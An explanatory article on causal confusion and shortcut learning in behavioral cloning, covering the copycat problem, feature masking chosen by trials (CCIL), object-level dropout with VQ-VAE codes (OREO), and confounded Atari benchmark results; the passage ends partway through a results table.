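# Object-Level Dropout, Information Bottlenecks and Attention Constraints Against Shortcuts in Imitation Learning

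## How a cloned policy comes to rely on the wrong feature

Imitation learning trains a machine to act using recordings of an expert, such as a human driver or a strong game player. Behavioral cloning is its simplest form. Engineers record what the expert observed and did at each moment. They then train a policy, a function that maps observations to actions, to output the expert's action for each recorded observation. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no reward function and no trial runs with a half-trained robot.

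The training is ordinary supervised learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists squared error, absolute error, hinge loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence among the common loss functions. For a policy that gives each possible action a probability, the usual choice is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

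Here $o_i$ is the $i$-th recorded observation, $a_i$ is the action the expert took, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives that action. The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on the expert's action, and no term in it depends on why the expert chose that action. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloning rewards a policy for matching the expert's action regardless of the evidence the policy used to predict it.

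A feature the expert acted on is a cause, and one that predicts the expert's action in the demonstrations without having determined it is a nuisance (some authors say confounder). Most recordings contain nuisances. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration, in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same images with the dashboard masked out. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. The second network has to rely on what is visible through the windshield, such as a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

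That is a thought experiment, but extra information also made the policy worse in the same researchers' tests. A rule such as "brake when the light is on" is a shortcut because it relies on a nuisance yet scores well on the demonstrations. Causal confusion is a cloned policy's reliance on a nuisance instead of a cause, and the policy fails when the two stop occurring together. Researchers have studied versions of this problem under several names. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) lists feedback-driven covariate shift, the copycat problem and confounding in driving.

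### One hundred frames at a traffic light

The copycat problem is causal confusion in which the nuisance variable is the expert's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, explain it with a car waiting at a red light. Suppose the driver is already braking before a 100-frame recording begins, and keeps braking through frame 60 while the light is red. At frame 61 the light turns green, and the driver presses the throttle from then until the recording ends.

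A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at frame 61, so it scores 99%. A policy that relies on the light but misreads it in three scattered frames after it has turned green scores 97%. If each policy gives its preferred action a probability equal to its own accuracy, the average loss is 0.056 for the first policy and 0.135 for the second, so training favors the policy that repeats the previous action.

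Once deployed, the policy that copies the previous action never moves. The previous action is now its own, and because it starts with the brake on, it brakes in every frame. The policy that relies on the light brakes three times and crosses the junction.

The recording contains only one frame in which the light is green and the brake is still on. The deployed copier meets this situation in every frame after the light turns green, so an error on 1% of the recorded frames becomes an error on all of those frames. This is an example of distribution shift, the difference between the observations in the demonstrations and those the policy meets when it acts. In imitation learning, the policy causes much of this shift itself, because its actions determine what it sees next.

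More recordings of the same kind do not help. The driver's action in this example carries about 0.97 bits of uncertainty per frame (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). Knowing the previous action removes about 0.90 of them, which leaves only 0.07 bits for the traffic light to remove. Ten thousand more recordings with the same proportions would not change these figures. Liu and colleagues give the same condition for a shortcut, which is that on successful demonstrations the real evidence adds almost nothing once the policy has the easy cue.

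Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found policies similar to the copier in a driving simulator. A stopped car in their recordings nearly always stayed stopped in the next frame, so their policies learned to link low speed with no acceleration and had trouble restarting, which they called the inertia problem. When they trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the share of episodes that failed because the car stayed stopped grew with the amount of data. Most of their best results came from only 10 hours.

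### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the fault

Researchers usually check a trained network by its accuracy on held-out data. In behavioral cloning, the held-out frames also come from the expert, so the nuisance predicts the action in them as well as it did in training. The copier would score about 99% on a new recording of the same junction. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting pattern as low open-loop loss (error on recorded observations) with poor closed-loop performance (results when the policy's own actions determine what it observes next).

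A policy can even have better held-out accuracy than another and still perform worse when deployed. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two driving policies, identical except that only one received the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it drove worse, covering 145 units of distance against 269 and needing 2.94 interventions against 1.30.

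Training a network to extract the right information can still make the policy worse. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot type a seven-digit password, a task in which it must know how many buttons it has already pressed. They added a loss that trained the network to report this count. The count became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%. They attribute this to the expert recordings containing few of the histories that a robot produces when it makes mistakes.

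Good held-out accuracy with bad performance can also have causes other than causal confusion, however. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a table game played with a peg and a ball, the fit to held-out human play rose from an $R^2$ of 0.44 to 0.67 as the demonstrations grew from 80,000 timesteps to 5 million, but the gap to human play stayed flat. *KlaskTron-IL* attributes this to compounding error, which can occur without any nuisance feature. A collision knocks the peg somewhere the human players never went, and the policy drifts to the wall because it has never seen a recovery.

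Telling the two apart requires an intervention, which means setting a feature to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to have. Intervening while the expert acts shows which features cause the expert's actions. For example, switching the brake light on by hand does not make the driver brake, so the light is not a cause of braking. We can also intervene on the policy's input to measure reliance, which is how much the policy's action changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed.

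Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, ran a test of the second kind on a drone policy cloned from about 5.5 million frames of simulated forest flight. The policy's median error on held-out frames was 0.02 meters per second, but it completed none of its 60 missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with the same input from another frame. Swapping the camera image or the goal changed the commanded velocity by 0.01 meters per second, while swapping the last command changed it by 0.85. For comparison, the expert's commands in two different frames typically differ by 1.13. The exact figures deserve some caution because a swap can create combinations that never occur in flight, such as a last command that contradicts the measured speed. Still, the 85-fold difference leaves little doubt that the policy relied on its last command and hardly used its camera.

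### Features that predict the action and features that do not

A driving policy should ignore both a cloud in the windshield view and the brake light on the dashboard, but only the brake light predicts braking. A method that discards whatever does not help predict the action will discard the cloud, but that criterion gives no reason to discard the brake light, which helps reduce the training loss. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues against relying on removing task-irrelevant information for this reason, since the cause and the nuisance are both strongly correlated with the expert's action and so both count as relevant.

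de Haan and colleagues estimated how much each input reveals about the expert's action in MountainCar, a small control task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, after adding the previous action to the inputs as a nuisance. The two causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the nuisance carried 0.654. A filter that kept the most informative inputs would therefore keep the nuisance before the weaker cause. Conditioning on the previous state and action did not separate them either, since all three then fell below 0.03 bits. More generally, Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, restates an earlier result that two causal models can produce the same training data and disagree about which feature will stay reliable. Choosing between them requires information beyond the recordings, from trials, an expert who can be questioned, or a person who already knows that brake lights do not cause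 braking.

A network does not always rely on the more predictive of two features. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reviews cases in which networks systematically relied on one feature over another that was equally or more predictive.

Whether a feature predicts the action depends on the recordings, so even a plain background can predict it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a bookshelf task in which a robot had to pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. The demonstrations paired a white background with the horizontal pull. In front of white, the cloned policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, causing the top book to fall. The policy succeeded in 44% of trials.

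### Confounded Atari

To test remedies, researchers need a case where they know which feature is the nuisance. De Haan and colleagues created one by printing the previous action on the screen of Atari games, as a small white number in the lower left corner. During training, the number shows the expert's last action, which predicts the next one because players tend to repeat actions. When the policy plays, the number shows the policy's own last action. On Pong, the policy trained with the number had a lower validation loss than the one trained without it, but earned a lower reward.

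*Object-Aware Regularization* extended this confounded Atari test to 27 games, with a single grayscale frame as the policy's input. Because raw scores differ wildly between games, it reports a human-normalized score:

$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{policy's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and the human reference player is 100%. If random play earns 100 points and the human earns 1,100, a policy with 600 points scores 50%. A score can exceed 100% or fall below zero, and a few games with very high scores can pull up the mean.

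Plain behavioral cloning averaged 82.0% on the original games and 73.2% on the confounded ones, a smaller drop than the brake-light story suggests. Adding the printed number lowered the score in 18 games, raised it in 8 and left it unchanged in one. The original games also contain nuisance features. In Pong, a policy trained on ordinary screens struggled when the experimenters masked the scoreboard, while a policy trained with the scoreboard masked handled both versions. So when a remedy raises scores on confounded Atari, the score alone doesn't show whether it reduced reliance on the printed number, reduced reliance on something else on the screen, or just made the network generalize better.

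### Restricting what the policy can use

One family of remedies leaves the cloning loss in place and limits what the policy can draw on. Its members differ in what they restrict and in how much the designer must know beforehand:

- A mask over learned factors of the image switches candidate features on or off, and trials in the environment or questions to the expert decide which mask to keep.
- Object-level dropout hides all the parts of an image representation that belong to one kind of object, at random, during training.
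- An information bottleneck penalizes the amount of information that the policy's internal representation keeps about its input.
- Adversarial removal trains a second network to recover one named nuisance from the representation, and trains the policy to make that recovery fail.
- Withholding an input takes away a whole channel, such as a speed reading or a camera, along with anything useful it carried.
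- Gaze supervision trains the policy's attention map, a picture of where in the image its internal activations are strongest, to match where a human looked.

Any of these can raise a score, but a higher score does not mean the confusion is cured. The policy's reliance on the nuisance may have disappeared, shrunk, or shifted to another nuisance. Lee's drone is a clear case of a shift. When Lee withheld the last command from the policy, the retrained policy copied the measured velocity instead. Swapping the velocity changed its command by 1.17 meters per second, and it also completed none of its 60 missions.

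In image classification, when a remedy for one shortcut appears to increase reliance on another, this is called the Whac-a-Mole effect. Alavi's analysis of a simple linear classifier shows why it is hard to diagnose from failures alone. Suppose the true feature has a weight of 3 in the decision, shortcut A a weight of 2 and shortcut B a weight of 4. On a picture where B misleads and A happens to point the right way, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the classifier is right. If training removes the reliance on A, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, a new mistake that looks as if the classifier had switched to B. In the version of the model trained by logistic regression, however, the weight on B has not changed. The mistake appears only because A no longer offsets B, and on pictures where both shortcuts mislead, the total has improved from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to 3 − 4 = −1. A new mistake after a remedy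 can therefore mean either that the classifier has come to rely more on another shortcut or that the remedy has exposed a reliance that was already there. Telling these apart requires measuring reliance on both shortcuts before and after the remedy.

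## Masks over learned factors, chosen by trials in the environment

de Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy for causal confusion in the same paper that described it, and feature masking in imitation learning starts there. Later papers call the method CCIL, after the paper's title. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, called factors. One network then learns to imitate the expert under many different masks, each of which hides some of the factors. Trials or expert queries then decide which mask to keep.

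### Splitting an image into factors

A mask over raw pixels would be of little use, since no single pixel is the ball or the printed number. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues therefore trained a β-VAE, which is a kind of autoencoder. An autoencoder has an encoder network that compresses an image into a few numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from them. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number, and the decoder receives a random draw from that range. For an image $x$ with factors $z$, a β-VAE maximizes

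$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\left(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second increasingly penalizes the encoder's output $q(z \mid x)$ as it departs from $p(z)$, a bell curve that is the same for every image. This penalty limits how much information about the image the factors can carry. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE, and larger values tighten the limit.

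In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) offer an explanation of why a tight limit tends to separate the properties of an image. Some properties, such as an object's position, matter more than others for redrawing the picture, so they should be encoded more precisely. The encoder sets the precision of each factor separately, so it does best when each property has its own factor. On images of a single blob, an ordinary VAE spread the horizontal and vertical positions over four factors, while a β-VAE used two.

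The limit also makes the reconstruction blurrier, and the network keeps the properties that help most in redrawing the picture. When Burgess and colleagues trained a network on images of small shapes and gradually loosened the limit, it encoded position first, then size, then shape and finally rotation. The objective doesn't include the expert's action, so a small object that determines the action could be among the last things encoded.

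de Haan and colleagues used 30 factors for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown, the smallest numbers that still gave good reconstructions by eye. They trained the encoder on a mix of expert play and random play. Their other two tasks, MountainCar and a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, needed no encoder because the inputs were already separate quantities.

### One network, many policies

A mask $G$ is a list of zeros and ones, one for each factor. The policy multiplies the factors $X$ by the mask and also receives the mask itself as an input:

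$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi\left([X \odot G,\; G]\right)$$

Training minimizes the usual cloning loss with masks drawn uniformly at random, so each factor is hidden half the time. The network also takes the mask as an input, which lets it distinguish a hidden factor from one whose value is zero and learn a different rule for each mask. A single training run therefore produces $2^n$ policies for $n$ factors.

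The brake-light example has two factors, a pedestrian and the light, so there are four possible masks. The network learns to brake for pedestrians if the mask keeps only the pedestrian, and to copy the light if it keeps only the light. If both are visible, the network can still use the light, and if neither is visible, it can only guess. Training improves all four policies without favoring the one that uses only the pedestrian. Ranking them by their fit to the demonstrations would favor a mask that keeps the light, so the choice among them has to be based on something other than the demonstrations.

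### Choosing a mask

The version that uses returns (the total reward in an episode) works as follows:

1. Draw a mask, run the policy under that mask for one episode and record the return.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the return from the mask, which gives each factor $i$ a weight $w_i$.
3. Draw the next mask, keeping factor $i$ with probability $\sigma(w_i/\tau)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights influence the draw.
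4. After the last episode, keep the factors with positive weights and hide the rest.

Suppose the brake-light policy earns a return of 10 when it sees only the pedestrian, 2 when it sees both features, and 0 under the other two masks. Keeping the pedestrian raises the average return from 0 to 6, so its weight is +6. Keeping the light lowers the average from 5 to 1, so its weight is −4. The chosen mask keeps the pedestrian and hides the light. The regression estimates one weight per factor (plus a constant) instead of scoring $2^n$ masks separately, but it assumes that each factor adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so it can give a misleading weight to a factor whose effect depends on which others are visible.

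The version that uses expert queries first runs the policy under random masks and collects the states it reaches. The expert then gives the right action for the states where the masked policies disagree most. A mask scores well if its policy agrees with the expert's answers, and the same regression finds the best mask.

Both versions use the policy's own behavior to separate the cause from the nuisance. Once the policy drives, the brake light reflects the policy's own braking, so a policy that relies on the light earns a low return or chooses different actions from the expert.

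### Results with and without trials

de Haan and colleagues tested the method on confounded versions of all five tasks. For comparison without trials, they took the same network and left every factor visible, which amounts to using the random masks as dropout during training. They report most of these results as curves, so the table describes them in words.

| Task | Inputs to mask | Possible masks | Mask chosen by returns | All inputs visible, no trials |
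|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 3 | 8 | Near the unconfounded policy after tens of episodes | Some gain |
| Hopper | 14 | 16,384 | Near the unconfounded policy after tens of episodes | Some gain |
| Pong | 30 | About 1.1 billion | Matched the unconfounded β-VAE policy | No gain |
| Enduro | 30 | About 1.1 billion | Clear gain | No gain |
| UpNDown | 50 | About 1.1 quadrillion | Matched the unconfounded β-VAE policy | Gain |

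On MountainCar and Hopper, the researchers checked that the chosen mask kept the true causes and left out the nuisance. MountainCar is a weak test of the search because it has only eight masks, which can all be tried in tens of episodes. Hopper is a better test, and there generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which learns by matching its own runs to the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well.

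The comparison without trials is somewhat unfair because the network had almost never trained under the mask it was tested with. With 30 factors, a random mask leaves everything visible about once in a billion draws. This mismatch, rather than the nuisance, may explain some of the gap on the Atari games. A randomly drawn mask would have been a better control. The highest score the method could reach on Atari is also lower than it appears from the table, because even without the printed number, the β-VAE policy scored below one trained directly on the images.

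A small number of expert queries improved the policy on MountainCar and Hopper. DAgger, a standard method that retrains the policy on expert labels for the situations it meets, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. But returns led to better final policies than queries did, and queries didn't work at all on the Atari games. de Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward.

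For Pong, they also checked what the chosen mask had hidden by replacing the hidden factors with random values and having the decoder redraw the screen. The printed number changed or became unreadable, while the ball and paddles stayed in place. When they did the same with a random mask that hid equally many factors, the ball and paddles changed a lot. This is better evidence than a score because it shows which feature the mask removed.

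### Why recorded data could not choose the mask

Causal discovery, the study of how to infer causes from data, has standard algorithms for data recorded without intervention. Applied to cloning, such an algorithm would test whether a factor still helps to predict the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. If so, it would treat the factor as a cause.

This reasoning requires a condition called faithfulness: a factor adds no further information about the action only if the expert did not use it. MountainCar violates this condition because the car's previous position, previous speed and last push exactly determine its current position and speed. Given those three values, the current position adds no information about the action, even though the expert acts on it.

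That is why, given the past, none of the three MountainCar inputs stood out. The nuisance is part of that past, so its true value is zero, but its estimate of 0.027 bits was higher than either cause's. Many other tasks have the same problem. The windshield frame never changes, and a robot's goal often stays fixed throughout an episode, so the past predicts both perfectly.

de Haan and colleagues also tried a different way of using the recordings, which was to start the search from masks that fit the demonstrations well. It helped in the early episodes on MountainCar and made little difference on Hopper. They attribute the method's performance mainly to the trials.

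### Whether images separate into clean factors

A policy cannot rely on a masked factor. But masking removes its reliance on the nuisance variable only if no other factor encodes that variable, and it is harmless only if the masked factor encodes nothing else. The main objection to the method is that learned factors may not separate the contents of an image this cleanly.

de Haan and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They rotated MountainCar's three inputs so that each became a blend of position, speed and previous action. After 30 episodes of trials, the policy scored −145, against −137 with the original inputs. After 20 expert queries it scored −165 against −140. Each time step costs one point in this task, so the blending cost 8 and 25 steps.

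Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that separating factors without labels is impossible unless the model and the data are already biased toward the right answer. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, found that models tend to blend correlated properties, a problem that matters even more for imitation. A β-VAE assumes that its factors vary independently. If two properties are correlated in the data, a model that gives each its own factor also assigns probability to combinations that rarely or never occur, so it fits the data worse than a model that blends them. In one of their datasets, object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, and even the best-separated of 180 models blended the two.

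In demonstrations, a nuisance is correlated with the causes almost by definition. This correlation pushes the encoder to blend the features that the mask has to separate. Training the encoder partly on random play may have helped de Haan and colleagues, since under random play the printed number has little to do with where the ball is.

Later attempts to use the method on images went poorly. The public code covered only MountainCar, so *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* used a re-implementation. A policy trained on the fixed β-VAE factors predicted the expert's actions no better than chance until the researchers also trained the encoder to predict actions. This fits the concern that factors good for reconstructing a screen may omit information needed to play. Without trials, the method scored about the same as plain cloning, and 100 episodes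 of trials on six games improved it only slightly. The re-implementation may have failed for reasons of its own, since it used different recordings and one frame instead of two. But Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021) also tried to use the method as a baseline for simulated driving and image-based robot control in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, and reported that it did not scale to either.

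Two papers also object to how de Haan and colleagues set up the problem. In their earlier copycat paper, Wen and colleagues pointed out that every experiment added the previous action to the inputs by hand, so none tested a nuisance that arose naturally. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that the causal framing confuses causality with distribution shift, and proposes measuring the shift and correcting for it directly. It grants that de Haan and colleagues would be right if an unobserved variable influenced both the observations and the expert's actions.

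### Later work on choosing features by interaction

Pfrommer and colleagues choose the mask without rewards or expert queries. They set the system's starting state and record what the expert does from there. At the first step nobody has acted yet, so a feature such as the brake light cannot reflect earlier braking. Their algorithm keeps a feature only if the feature and the expert's next few actions both vary with the same part of the starting state, and it masks the rest. Under their assumptions, it never masks a true cause of the expert's actions. It still needs cleanly separated factors, and they tested it only on two small control tasks, CartPole and Reacher.

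*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the most direct successor to CCIL, drops that requirement. It applies random masks to the features of an ordinary image network inside ACT, a policy that predicts a sequence of actions at once. In simulation, a two-armed robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay in fixed positions during training and were removed for the test.

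Plain ACT completed the transfer in 89% of episodes with the extra cubes present and in 23% without them. Without the extra cubes, the masked policy succeeded in 82% of episodes using a mask chosen by returns over 50 trials, and in 48% using a random mask. The random-mask result, a control that the 2019 experiments lacked, suggests that training under masks and choosing among them each contributed a good part of the gain. With every feature visible, the masked policy's success rate fell to 2%, and Chen and colleagues suspect that one reason is the lack of training under that mask. Plain ACT reached 91% when its demonstrations varied the extra cubes and often included only a few, but that required new demonstrations.

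The 82% warrants caution for two reasons. First, 50 returns cannot determine weights for the network's 153,600 features, so the search can't have identified the nuisance features one by one. Second, Chen and colleagues do not state whether the extra cubes were present during the trials. In confounded Atari, the policy's own play separates the nuisance from the cause, but these cubes stay where they are whatever the robot does. If the cubes were present, a policy that relied on them would still earn a high return, and the trials would give little reason to reject it. If the cubes were absent, the search had access to the test conditions.

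Chen and colleagues also prove that dependencies among the features do not prevent a network from learning the expert's rule once the right features are known. This does not answer the older objection, because a single image feature can respond to both the red cube and its neighbors, and a mask can only keep or hide the whole feature.

Another line of work avoids trials by starting from a causal diagram. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the imitation backdoor criterion, a rule that uses the diagram to select the inputs for each action. When the criterion holds, ordinary behavioral cloning on those inputs is enough, and in a simulation the resulting policy matched the expert's performance. But someone has to supply the diagram, and for camera images they must first decide what the variables are.

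## Dropping whole objects at random during training

De Haan and colleagues' method uses trials or experts to choose a mask, but trials of a half-trained driving policy can be dangerous and experts can be expensive. Jongjin Park, Younggyo Seo and colleagues tried to avoid both in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. Their method, OREO, hides whole kinds of object at random while the policy trains and hides nothing once it is deployed.

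According to Park and colleagues, a cloned policy tends to rely on a small region of the image, usually the one showing the most noticeable effect of the action, and to ignore subtle or complicated causes. OREO is meant to make the policy use every object in view.

### Sorting the screen into codes

To hide an object, the method needs to know which parts of the image belong to it, and the recordings contain no such labels. OREO gets its groups from a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a model that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Like the β-VAE, it is an autoencoder, but its encoder produces a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the image. The model then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a learned list of $K$ prototype vectors. If $h_i$ is the encoder's vector for cell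 $i$ and $e_k$ is the $k$-th prototype, the cell's code is

$$q(i) = \arg\min_{k} \lVert h_i - e_k \rVert_2$$

The decoder receives only the chosen prototypes. Park and colleagues used a set of 512 prototypes on grayscale screens of 84 × 84 pixels. Three of the encoder's layers each halve the resolution, which leaves a grid of roughly 10 × 10 cells. Choosing one of 512 prototypes takes 9 bits per cell, so the screen shrinks from about 56,000 bits to about 900.

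Training minimizes three terms, where $x$ is the image, $d(e)$ is the decoder's reconstruction, and $\text{sg}$ means that training treats the bracketed quantity as a constant:

$$\lVert x - d(e) \rVert^2 + \lVert \text{sg}[h] - e \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert \text{sg}[e] - h \rVert^2$$

The first term rewards accurate redrawing. The second moves each prototype toward the encoder vectors that selected it. The third, with β set to 0.25, keeps the encoder's vectors near their prototypes so that they don't keep switching from one prototype to another. Choosing the nearest prototype has no gradient, so training copies the gradient from the decoder's input back to the encoder.

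The second term explains why patches that look alike end up with the same code. Like a clustering algorithm, it moves each prototype toward the average of the vectors assigned to it. Van den Oord and colleagues also argue that a model with so few codes uses them for features that span many pixels, such as objects, rather than local noise. When Park and colleagues colored the cells of eight games by code, the two paddles in Pong had similar colors, and so did the carrots in Gopher.

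These groups are only loosely "objects", because a code reflects only appearance. Both Pong paddles can share a code, although the player controls only one. An object that covers several patches may also have several codes. If it has three, and each is dropped independently with probability one half, the whole object is hidden only one time in eight. Park and colleagues found that a codebook could be too small or too large. This is probably because a small one merges different objects and a large one splits a single object.

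### One coin toss per code

The policy then trains as follows:

1. Train the VQ-VAE on the demonstration images and store the code of every cell.
2. Copy the weights of its encoder into the policy's own encoder $f$, which continues to train.
3. For each training image, toss a coin for each code, so that $m_k$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise.
4. Give every cell the result for its code, $M_i = m_{q(i)}$, and minimize the cloning loss on the masked features.

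$$L = -\log \pi\left(a \,\Big|\, \frac{f(x) \odot M}{1-p}\right)$$

Park and colleagues set $p$ to 0.5 and drew five masks for each image. Training took six hours, compared with three for plain cloning, because of the extra VQ-VAE.

Dividing by $1-p$ keeps each feature's average during training equal to its value at deployment. With $p = 0.5$, a feature with the value 4 becomes 0 in half of the draws and 8 in the other half, which averages to 4. The correction matches only the average, though. If a screen contains ten codes, the policy receives all ten together, as it does at deployment, in only about one training draw in a thousand.

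Suppose the printed number in confounded Pong has its own code. Dropout removes the number in half of the draws, and in those draws the policy can lower its loss only by using what remains, such as the ball and the paddles. The network therefore has to learn a rule that works without the number, but it need not follow that rule when the number is visible, as it always is at deployment.

The mask may also hide less than it seems to. Based on the layer sizes Park and colleagues list for the VQ-VAE encoder, each cell of the final grid can draw on a window about 70 pixels wide, on a screen 84 pixels wide. A trainable encoder could therefore encode the number in neighboring cells that the mask leaves visible.

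### Single units and square blocks

Ordinary dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, turns off each unit of the network independently. It works poorly on image features because, as Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018) point out in *DropBlock*, neighboring units in a feature map carry closely related information, so the information in a unit that is turned off still reaches the next layer through its neighbors. Their method, also called DropBlock, turns off square blocks of adjacent units. On ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, a standard network reached 76.5% accuracy with neither method, 76.8% with dropout and 78.1% with DropBlock. The network trained with DropBlock also tended to respond to several regions of an image, while the unmodified network focused on one or a few.

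A square block covers one area, but patches that belong together may be far apart. A block can hide one paddle in Pong and leave the other visible, or hide half a car along with some road. OREO instead hides all cells that share a given code, wherever they are.

Park and colleagues used both methods as baselines. They ran dropout with the same $p$ of 0.5 as OREO, and DropBlock with its default settings, a $p$ of 0.3 and blocks of 3 × 3 cells. DropBlock probably hid the printed number much less often than OREO did, because the number sits near the lower left corner. In the algorithm that Ghiasi and colleagues published, blocks must lie entirely inside the grid, so a corner cell belongs to one possible block and an interior cell to nine. Raising $p$ from 0.25 to 0.75 also improved OREO's scores, so part of its lead may come from hiding more.

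### What dropping does to two matching features

A small calculation shows what to expect from random dropping. Li, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Balanced Dropout*, restate an earlier result for linear regression. When training drops each feature with probability $p$ and rescales the survivors, the squared error averaged over all the masks is

$$\sum_i \Big(y_i - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i\sum_j (x_{ij}w_j)^2$$

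The first sum is the ordinary error with everything visible. The second is a penalty on the size of each weight, and its multiplier is 1 when $p = 0.5$.

Let $y$ be +1 when the driver brakes and −1 otherwise, and suppose that a pedestrian feature and the brake light both equal $y$ in every recorded frame. The loss per frame is then $(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + w_2^2$. Setting its derivatives to zero gives $w_1 = w_2 = 1 - w_1 - w_2$, so both weights are 1/3. On the recordings the output is 2/3, which has the right sign. If a pedestrian is in the road (+1) but the brake light is off (−1), the output drops to 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, which favors neither braking nor driving on.

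Without dropout, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the recordings perfectly. In the new situation, putting all the weight on the pedestrian gives an output of 1, and putting it all on the light gives −1. Dropout rules out both the best and the worst of these policies.

The features need not match exactly. In the table below, the less reliable feature agrees with the driver's action in 90% of frames. The last two columns show the output when a pedestrian is present and the light is off.

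| Recordings | Weights without dropout (pedestrian, light) | Weights with dropout | Output without dropout | Output with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always match the action | Any pair adding up to 1 | 0.33, 0.33 | Depends on the pair | 0 |
| Light matches in 90% of frames | 1, 0 | 0.40, 0.24 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Pedestrian matches in 90% of frames | 0, 1 | 0.24, 0.40 | −1 | −0.17 |

In the second row, dropout makes the model rely on the nuisance, which ordinary regression would not do. In the third, where the nuisance is the better predictor, dropout reduces this reliance but does not eliminate it. Dropout spreads reliance over the features that predict the action, regardless of which one is the cause.

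*Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes the same sharing in ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights and so lets variables substitute for each other. A policy that outputs probabilities is closer to logistic regression, but *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) shows that dropout there also, to a first approximation, penalizes squared weights after the inputs are rescaled. A deep network is more flexible than either model because it can learn one rule for when a nuisance is visible and another for when it is hidden. Li and colleagues warn that, as a practical consequence, a model trained with dropout may still fail when inputs that were correlated in training no longer are.

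The calculation does show one advantage of OREO over ordinary dropout. Dropping all cells that share a code together stops a feature from gaining influence merely by covering more of the screen. Suppose the pedestrian occupies one cell and the nuisance three, and all four always match the action during training. Dropping cells separately gives each a weight of 1/5, so the nuisance has three times the pedestrian's influence, and the output is −2/5 when they disagree. If the nuisance's three cells are dropped together, their total weight is 1/3, the same as the pedestrian's, and the output is 0.

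Park and colleagues acknowledge that OREO does not identify which objects are causes. They argue that nobody yet knows how to extract clean causal variables from images, and that encouraging a policy to attend to all objects is a reasonable direction in the meantime. This argument is convincing for the worst case, in which the policy would otherwise rely almost entirely on one nuisance, because making it use every object will usually help. The argument is weaker for scenes with many kinds of nuisance and one small cause, because equal attention then gives most of the influence to the nuisances.

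### Scores on 27 games

The demonstrations for the confounded Atari test were the last 20 or 50 recorded episodes of a trained game-playing network. Park and colleagues trained each method eight times on each Atari game and scored each policy over 100 episodes. Besides dropout and DropBlock, they tried two methods that alter the training images. Cutout blanks out a random square, and RandomShift moves the whole picture by a few pixels.

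| Method | Mean human-normalized score | Median | Mean without Boxing | Games above plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% | 58.9% | – |
| Cutout | 69.5% | 42.0% | 53.5% | 14 of 27 |
| Dropout | 79.0% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 21 of 27 |
| RandomShift | 88.1% | 47.6% | 56.5% | 14 of 27 |
| DropBlock | 91.7% | 49.8% | 65.8% | 24 of 27 |
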